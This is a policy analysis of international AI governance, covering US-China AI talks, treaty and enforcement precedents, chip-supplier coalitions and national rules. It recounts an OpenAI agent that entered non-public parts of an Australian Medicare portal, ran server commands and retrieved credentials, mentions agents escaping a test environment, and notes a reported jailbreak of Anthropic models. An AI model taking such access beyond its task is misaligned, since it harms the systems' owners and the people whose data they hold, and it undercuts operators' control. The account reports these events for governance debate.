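Neither government has publicly said what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article shows why the definition matters with a June case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether the access was serious enough to report.

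The channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and got into the network of a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, compares the channel to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, but he points out that the United States and China have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. A government can also warn only about incidents that it knows of and is willing to admit, and the channel gives neither country a right to check on the other.

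The two governments also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though analysts thought the working-level contacts might make relations more durable.

### What officials said about Shenzhen

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An advisory body would cover these subjects. China's summary of the September agreement had not mentioned them.

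After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to something more ambitious, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he gave a narrower version, that no *major* military operation should start without a human being involved. A commander who approved an offensive and then let software choose every target would satisfy the narrower version but not the broader one.

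China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi's proposal that the two countries coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. President Biden and Xi had made a smaller but clearer commitment in November 2024, when both governments recorded in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

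That same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled after the summit, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami.

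### How the United States could join

The president or his diplomats negotiate a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to it, and the president then decides whether to ratify it. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and nobody can make him negotiate or ratify a treaty he opposes.

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats limited power over AI policy. They won both houses of Congress and take control in January. They can then hold hearings, fund research on verification and pass bills on frontier AI, though Trump can veto the bills. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which no party has held since the 1960s, so even a Democratic president in 2029 would need many Republican votes. The elections may also have made a deal with China harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see Washington's shifting politics and the new chip restrictions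 as tests of the truce between the two countries.

The Senate has accepted foreign inspectors before. In April 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, despite having a Republican majority under a Democratic president, Bill Clinton. The convention lets international inspectors into private American chemical plants. But the Senate insisted that no sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory, and Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Senators would probably ask for similar exceptions in an AI treaty, perhaps including a ban on taking models out of American buildings. An exception for secrets is reasonable, but a president could also use it to keep inspectors out of the data centres that matter most, and other countries would adopt the same exception.

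Two years later the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued, among other things, that inspectors could not reliably detect small explosions. Ronald Reagan, who had spent years denouncing earlier arms agreements, had won the Senate's approval for his 1987 missile treaty by 93 to 5. If Trump changed his mind about AI, he might have a better chance than a Democrat of winning the necessary Republican votes.

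American presidents can also make agreements without two-thirds of the Senate. Congress can approve an agreement by a majority in each house, as it did for the 1972 deal that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. In today's Senate, though, a bill usually needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Democratic control of Congress makes this route more plausible, but only if the president is willing.

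A president can also join an agreement without Congress, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Trump left it as soon as he could, then left again after Joe Biden rejoined. An AI agreement made this way could start quickly and end just as quickly. A 1961 law also bars presidents from agreeing to militarily significant limits on US armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, and lawyers would argue over whether frontier models count as armaments. Congress would probably have to pass a law anyway before foreign inspectors could enter a private data centre against its owner's wishes.

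### What followed when inspectors found violations

If both countries did join, somebody would have to respond when one of them cheated. The IAEA can report a violation and withdraw its own help, but it leaves harsher measures to the Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, works in much the same way. Akash Wasil, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, examined the two bodies' responses to Iran, Syria and Russia. He concludes that enforcement depends heavily on what the great powers want, as Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*

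The longest case, Iran, began in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there. IAEA inspectors investigated, and in September 2005 the agency's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. No permanent member of the Security Council used its veto, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006. The pressure helped bring about a deal in 2015, in which Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. But Trump withdrew in 2018, arguing that the deal gave Iran too much and provided too little inspection, and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later.

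On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in violation. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran then suspended cooperation and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged plants but not to the bombed enrichment sites. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA still lacked the declarations and access it needed to rule out diversion.

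The bombs wrecked equipment but also ended much of the monitoring that had shown where the uranium was. An attack on a data centre could have the same result, or a worse one. It would destroy the chips but not necessarily the model, which engineers could have copied to another site beforehand.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran. He says that nobody really doubted the inspectors' main conclusions, yet countries went to war anyway. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure enriched uranium, but they could not tell whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had. AI inspectors might similarly know what is in the ten largest data centres but miss a company's decision to switch off a safety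 feature that was slowing down its research.

Brundage still likes the idea of an IAEA for AI. He thinks the supply of AI chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, and that countries agree on some dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. He concludes that such an agency may be necessary but would not settle what to do about a country that refuses to follow the rules.

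North Korea shows how little an early warning can achieve. In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, and in April 1993 the Board referred it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production for eight years under IAEA monitoring, but it collapsed in 2002 over a secret uranium programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in October 2006 tested a bomb. The Council imposed nuclear sanctions five days after the test, more than thirteen years after the Board's finding. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

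Russia used its veto to protect its ally Syria. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, the United States threatened to strike, and Syria agreed to join the chemical weapons treaty. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some weapons and used them again. In 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for an attack that had killed more than 80 people. Russia vetoed sanctions that year, and later vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. The OPCW's members then voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, but stronger measures stayed blocked. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

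The OPCW could do even less about Russia, which has its own veto in the UN Security Council. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW analysed samples from the front line and found a riot-control agent, which the treaty bans as a method of warfare, but it did not say who had used it. Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation into the alleged violations. Russia had already failed to win re-election to the organisation's Executive Council in November 2023. Any member could have demanded a "challenge inspection", which can begin at 12 hours' notice, but no country used that power in the treaty's first 28 years.

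The United States and China are permanent members of the UN Security Council. If either broke an AI treaty, it could veto any penalty against itself, as Russia can now. Referring violations to the Council might therefore work against Iran or Syria, but not against the two countries an AI agency would most need to deter.

### When the threat is not believable

The two-country example in the case for an agency shows what this does to deterrence. There, cheating stopped paying once the chance of being caught exceeded one quarter, provided that punishment always followed. Now let *p* be the chance of being caught and *s* the chance that punishment follows. If a cheat that escapes punishment keeps the whole gain, cheating is worthwhile unless

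*p* × *s* > ¼

To deter cheating, the Council would have to punish at least 28 per cent of the cheats caught if inspectors catch 90 per cent of them, and at least 63 per cent if inspectors catch only 40 per cent. Spending money on better sensors would do little to deter a country that expects a friendly Council member to veto its punishment.

The other country can act without the Council, though. If American inspectors found a secret Chinese training run, the United States could stop limiting its own developers, and nobody could veto that. In the example, this cut the cheating country's score from 5 to 2. It is the most believable penalty between two great powers, but it works only if the victim can catch up, and because it ends the agreement, governments would hesitate to use it over a small violation.

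The Council may also be too slow. It imposed sanctions on Iran fifteen months after the Board's finding in 2005. A developer could finish five consecutive 90-day training runs in that time. Brundage draws a comparison with "breakout time", the time a country needs to make a bomb once it decides to. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away. He thinks the equivalent for some dangerous changes in AI could be months or only seconds. An agency could not convene its board in seconds, so for the fastest dangers it would have to rely on safeguards already in place.

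Negotiators have already found a way around both the veto and the delay. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" clause. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China had tried to delay them.

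An AI treaty could use the same kind of clause. A country's access to new chips or foreign models might lapse 30 days after inspectors reported a serious violation, unless a majority of the other members voted to continue it. However, Russia and China declared the renewed sanctions on Iran invalid, and a penalty that depends on trade is much weaker if large trading countries ignore it. Any country that can trigger the clause could also misuse it. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want to rely on the other's good faith, so inspectors would have to find a violation before any country could trigger the penalty.

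### Countries that stopped

The famous failures make nuclear controls look less effective than they have been, because people hear less about weapons that were never built. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors then examined its records and plants and found no sign that it had hidden material. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after American and British officials gathered detailed intelligence about it. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus returned the warheads the Soviet Union had left on their territory. These countries had different motives, including money, security promises and a wish to end their isolation. Inspection mattered because it let others confirm that these countries had stopped.

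The fate of some countries that gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programs will discourage others. Rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew Libya's leader in 2011, and Russia invaded Ukraine despite the assurances it gave in 1994. A government asked to give up frontier AI would want a more reliable guarantee.

Some warnings about nuclear programmes came in time to act on. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, which quickly pressed Taiwan to close the reactor that could have supplied it with plutonium. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and could hardly refuse. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The inspectors were right, but the United States ignored them and invaded with its allies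 two weeks later.

The chemical weapons treaty offers the most encouraging evidence about great powers. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian or American, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Russia and the United States both missed their deadlines, and Western governments say that Russia secretly kept a nerve agent programme. Even so, both countries destroyed their declared stockpiles under foreign inspection, although as permanent members of the UN Security Council they could have vetoed any punishment. But they no longer valued most of these weapons, whereas the United States and China both consider AI essential to their economic and military power.

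Wasil argues that no agreement should be expected to hold forever, but that an AI agreement would succeed if it gave researchers enough time to learn how to control advanced systems. He imagines a joint laboratory having 10, 30 or 50 years to do this. Even the eight-year freeze in North Korea might look like a success by that standard, if somebody used the time well. But Wasil wrote in 2024, and at the current pace of AI development few governments would count on having even ten years.

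### A deal between Washington and Beijing

The two governments could leave the UN out and inspect each other. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah, for 13 years. They watched what left the plants without needing to know everything that happened inside, and inspectors might do the same at a large data centre. Argentina and Brazil, which had each run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 that still works alongside the IAEA.

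An agreement between the United States and China is the most direct way to slow the AI race between them, and it avoids most of the American objections to a global regulator. No board of other governments could outvote the United States. But either president could block the agreement, and so could 34 US senators if it were a treaty. Either country could also leave later. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and Russia ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew.

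The American and Chinese presidents could begin with matching promises. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. There was no treaty, and no inspectors checked. On AI, the two presidents might promise not to give an AI system control of nuclear weapons, or to test new models for their ability to help make biological weapons. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

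An agreement between only the United States and China would not cover developers elsewhere. A company in the Gulf or Europe could continue a training run that both countries had banned, if it could get the chips. Other countries would also have to live with rules they had no part in making.

### A coalition of chip suppliers

The countries that control the supply of chips, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, could set conditions for buying them. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a similar plan, "Chips for Peace", in 2024. In Wasil's summary, the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and control chip exports.

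Nuclear suppliers provide a precedent for restricting a buyer without asking the UN Security Council. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a small group of exporting countries agreed on common conditions for their nuclear sales. The group now has 48 members, including China and Russia, and decides by consensus.

The plan would need only a few suppliers, so each would have a lot of power to block it. The Dutch government could refuse to restrict ASML's sales of chip-printing machines, and the United States could refuse to regulate its own developers. The United States already leads Pax Silica, the supply-chain group, but uses it to build up its partners' technology industries, not to restrain frontier AI. US chip restrictions are meant to keep China behind. Accepting inspectors would not get China the restricted chips, so the restrictions give it no reason to let inspectors in.

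The leverage may also shrink as Washington uses it. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200s it can still buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Chinese commentators argue that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. If the coalition wants to trade chips for inspection, it should make the offer while China still needs them.

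Supply controls would not reach the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that companies already own, most of them American. They would also do little about models that anyone can download. A customer can also use a chip in Malaysia without importing it, as the rules on rented chips that the Commerce Department announced in November show. Suppliers would therefore have to monitor cloud companies as well as chip shipments.

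### A club with its own market

Countries that buy AI could also form a club and refuse models from developers that have not passed agreed tests or accepted inspection. Robert Trager's certification scheme would work in much the same way. The economist William Nordhaus proposed similar clubs for climate policy in 2015. In his model, even a small tariff on outsiders could lead many countries to join, because they would lose more from the tariff than they gained by staying out and benefiting from other countries' efforts.

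The 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer worked partly because members restricted trade in those gases with countries outside the treaty. Every country eventually joined. The chemical industry also found affordable substitutes. A country that gave up the best AI models might find substitutes much harder to get, unless it was willing to buy them from China.

Canada and the 19 other countries that called for stronger oversight in September could start such a club, but without the United States it would need a large market, such as the whole EU, to have much influence. Most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad, so the companies would have a lot to lose. No outsider could veto the club, but the United States could retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.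 A few large members might then decide that exporting cars to the United States matters more than inspecting American AI, and the club would lose most of its market.

Even a successful club would cover only what developers want to sell to its members. A company could train a dangerous model and use it privately for research, and a government could build one for its armed forces. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test environment, before any sale. So a club could make commercial AI safer without the consent of the United States or China, but it would have no right to inspect the laboratories where the most capable models first run.

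## Can national rules manage risks that cross borders?

A country that belongs to no AI agency, treaty or club has to rely on its own laws, as the United States recommends. That works if a government can protect its people from AI that companies train and run abroad. Two events tested this in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal and a decision in Washington took two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

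### What Washington asks of developers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its frontier models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to check it again. A committee of independent directors should then read the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

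Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. A signatory that openly skipped the audits would break no law, though one that lied to its customers about them might face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for deception. The executive order that Trump signed the same day requires even less of developers, since it only directs federal agencies to use his new name for AI.

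Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a defence under secretary will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, so for now a company that reports late risks little beyond the leaders' disapproval unless it has broken an existing law.

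Under the executive order of 2 June, the review of new models is voluntary. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The order could still become the basis for "more substantial federal oversight", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

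The companies might also get a regulator of their own. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that can fine or expel the American brokers who fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. The body's approval would then be very like the licence that Sacks told the G20 would be a disaster.

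No such body exists yet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that the task force will implicitly approve the six companies setting one up. It also notes that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversaw FINRA when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Laws that bind

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Developers above its compute threshold have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety plan. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require yearly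 independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state to do so according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws apply to all the leading American developers, which do business in all three states. They might legally apply to a large Chinese developer, but Illinois would struggle to audit one in Hangzhou. Congress may also weaken the laws. In June the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

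The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agent that got into the Australian portal was an internal one.

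### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the Australian state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

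After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's security team reviewed earlier agent activity and had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. The agency checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

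| Cause of the delay | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| One Australian agency had the email but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

A law like New York's, which requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, would have saved at least 26 of those days if it had covered the breach and required the company to tell Australia. California's 15-day limit would have saved at least 14. Neither would have shortened the longest delay, because the company had not yet noticed the breach. Better monitoring of its agents might have, and the accord's signatories have since promised to improve monitoring.

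California's law was already in force in June, but it probably did not apply because its reporting duty mainly covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Reports under the law go to the state's emergency services office, not to foreign victims.

The clearest candidate for a charge in Australia is the federal offence of unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, says in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that this offence fits AI agents poorly, because an agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend anything in law. A prosecutor would have to prove the company had the necessary intention or knowledge, which is very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither ordered nor foresaw.

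The incident may not have been a hack. Archived copies of the portal suggest that an upgrade in March 2025 allowed guest access, and that the site's code sent visitors' queries through it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays this finding from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, along with the view of Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that it was "still unclear". But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI said that the model had run commands on the server and retrieved credentials (passwords or access keys).

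Before that admission, OpenAI had said in an email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The later statement may reflect a more thorough investigation, but Australia had to rely on the company's account both times. Neither the company nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by early October.

OpenAI also decided which Australian bodies to tell. In June, its models had reached three other systems, belonging to a state crime-statistics bureau, a state health department and the national health institute. The company informed the health department on 10 September, the bureau on 18 September and the institute only on 24 September. It said the last case fell below its thresholds for disclosure, but did not reveal most of those thresholds.

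### What Australia did about it

Australia's response to the OpenAI Medicare breach shows that a national government can do a good deal. Within seven weeks of the public announcement, officials had completed a rapid review and the government had accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and legislation is due in 2027.

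A failure-to-prevent offence could solve the problem that Hattie describes. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if its associates pay a bribe for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to stop them. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the directors intended. Under a similar offence for AI, a court would decide whether OpenAI had taken proper care with its agents, not whether an agent can have a guilty mind.

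OpenAI would probably obey such a law, because it wants Australian customers and would rather avoid a dispute with an American ally. It has apologised, offered the affected agencies technical help, and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. A small, poor country might have received the same email but would have been much less likely to get an executive to answer questions about it.

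The episode also gives some support to Kratsios's advice that countries build their own capacity. Five of the nine days after the email arrived were spent finding it, reading it and confirming the problem, so better handling of incoming email would have helped more than a treaty. But Australia already had an AI Safety Institute and a capable signals intelligence agency, and neither is known to have spotted the breach before OpenAI's email.

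### Eighteen days without two models

The other test began on 12 June 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person". In export law, that term covers most people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

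A report from Amazon prompted the letter. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The letter followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's findings. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after it sought limits on how its models could be used.

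The law firm Alston & Bird points out that Trump's executive order, issued only ten days earlier, had expressly disclaimed any power to license AI models. The Commerce Department instead relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It is unclear whether that law covers a foreigner's use of a model on American servers, because the software never leaves the country. An American customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers.

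The US government opposes licensing, but it in effect required a licence for two models, and every user in the world lost access to them. Foreign governments had no formal part in the decision, and a hospital in Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 could not easily have challenged it in an American court. American officials say sovereignty means each country making its own rules for AI, but that did not help other countries keep the models running.

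Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that uses a standard process to review the security of every developer's frontier models. It would have emergency powers designed for this purpose and protection against capture by industry. It would also work towards mutual recognition of reviews with allied countries. The agency would still be a national regulator, but other countries could understand its decisions and perhaps influence them.

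### When home rules are enough

Supporters of national rules can cite both cases. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so two governments can reach nearly all of them without creating a new agency. The June letter shows how quickly one government can act. If the danger was real, Washington contained it in about a day, and an international board would have taken longer. National authorities can also seize documents, question staff and bring criminal charges, all of which the IAEA leaves to its members.

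AI companies reported many of this year's incidents themselves. OpenAI told dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. The breach in Australia, in which a table of medicine prices was stolen, did little harm. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called it "relatively minor", although he also found it unacceptable. An international inspectorate would be an expensive response to a breach of this size.

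Yet this record depends heavily on companies' goodwill. A company that expects fines and lawsuits after each disclosure has less reason to make the next one, unless the penalty for silence is worse. Outsiders sometimes discover what a company misses or doesn't disclose. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, linked OpenAI to groups of agents that had probed the Australian health institute and two American sites in May and June. But a victim may never learn what happened if neither the company nor an outside researcher contacts it.

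The developer's home government also has a conflict of interest. Suppose a safeguard would cost American companies 10 and prevent harm worth 24, spread across the world in proportion to users. If a quarter of the users were American, Americans would avoid 6 of that harm. A government that counted only its own people would reject the safeguard, although the world would be better off by 14. In practice Washington also cares about its allies, and companies care about their foreign customers, so the bias is smaller than this. The June shutdown shows that the bias can also lead to too much control, because the same government had little reason to count the harm to people elsewhere who lost Fable 5.

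National rules are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. A letter to an open-weight developer in Hangzhou would have no effect on copies already downloaded in São Paulo. China's own rules on generative AI might not help either, because they cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not what a foreigner does with a Chinese model on a rented server in a third country.

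### Which gaps an international body could close

Countries that could be harmed by an accident abroad need, most basically, to be told when one happens. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a state to warn, directly or through the IAEA, any other state that a serious release may affect. The United States is a party to the convention, which gives nobody the right to inspect an American reactor.

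A similar treaty for AI would close the gap exposed by the Australian case, as long as it covered breaches as well as catastrophes. The American task force will already collect warnings from developers, so the US government would only have to pass on the relevant ones. An advisory body could prepare for this by agreeing on a definition of an incident and keeping a list of whom to call in each country. With that list, the next case would not have to depend on an email to a public inbox, though the body could not make anyone use it.

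Two governments could agree sooner to tell each other about AI incidents. Australia and the United States already share intelligence every day and could add AI incidents without much trouble. But each agreement helps only its signatories. Australia would have learned nothing through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up, and a country with no close ties to either would still depend on the company to report an incident.

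The table compares what each arrangement could do about the gaps these cases exposed. The last two columns assume that the governments concerned agree to the necessary powers.

| Gap | Advisory body | Bilateral arrangement | Inspection agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the victim | Could pass on voluntary reports | Could require warnings between two countries | Could require warnings among all members |
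| The victim cannot check the company's account | Could study what the company offers | Could give the partner access to logs | Could demand logs and question staff |
| A government cuts off a model abroad | Could help countries plan for it | Could promise notice and consultation | Could do nothing without a separate promise of supply |
| A developer runs a dangerous model internally | Could test it only by invitation | Could allow mutual inspection | Could inspect large declared sites |
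| Anyone can download a dangerous model | Could test it and warn defenders | Could set release rules for two countries | Could check it before release but not after |

The clearest advantage of an inspection agency is that it could check a company's account of an incident. Inspectors with a right to the logs could have settled whether the agent took credentials, and whether it broke in or used access that had been left open. They would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agent was running on computers that OpenAI had no reason to hide, and counting the chips would have revealed nothing wrong. To catch this sort of failure, an agency would have to audit how companies supervise their agents, as the accord's outside auditors are supposed to do. That is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it gets harder every month as the number of agents grows.

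Inspection would not help with a shutdown like the one in June. The IAEA cannot order a country to sell reactor fuel, but it keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. The closest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model that a country can run on its own computers. It would not always match the best American model, but no foreign government could switch it off. Open-weight models are the hardest for any regulator to control, but they are also a country's best protection against a foreign regulator, so many governments will be reluctant to support rules that would take them away.
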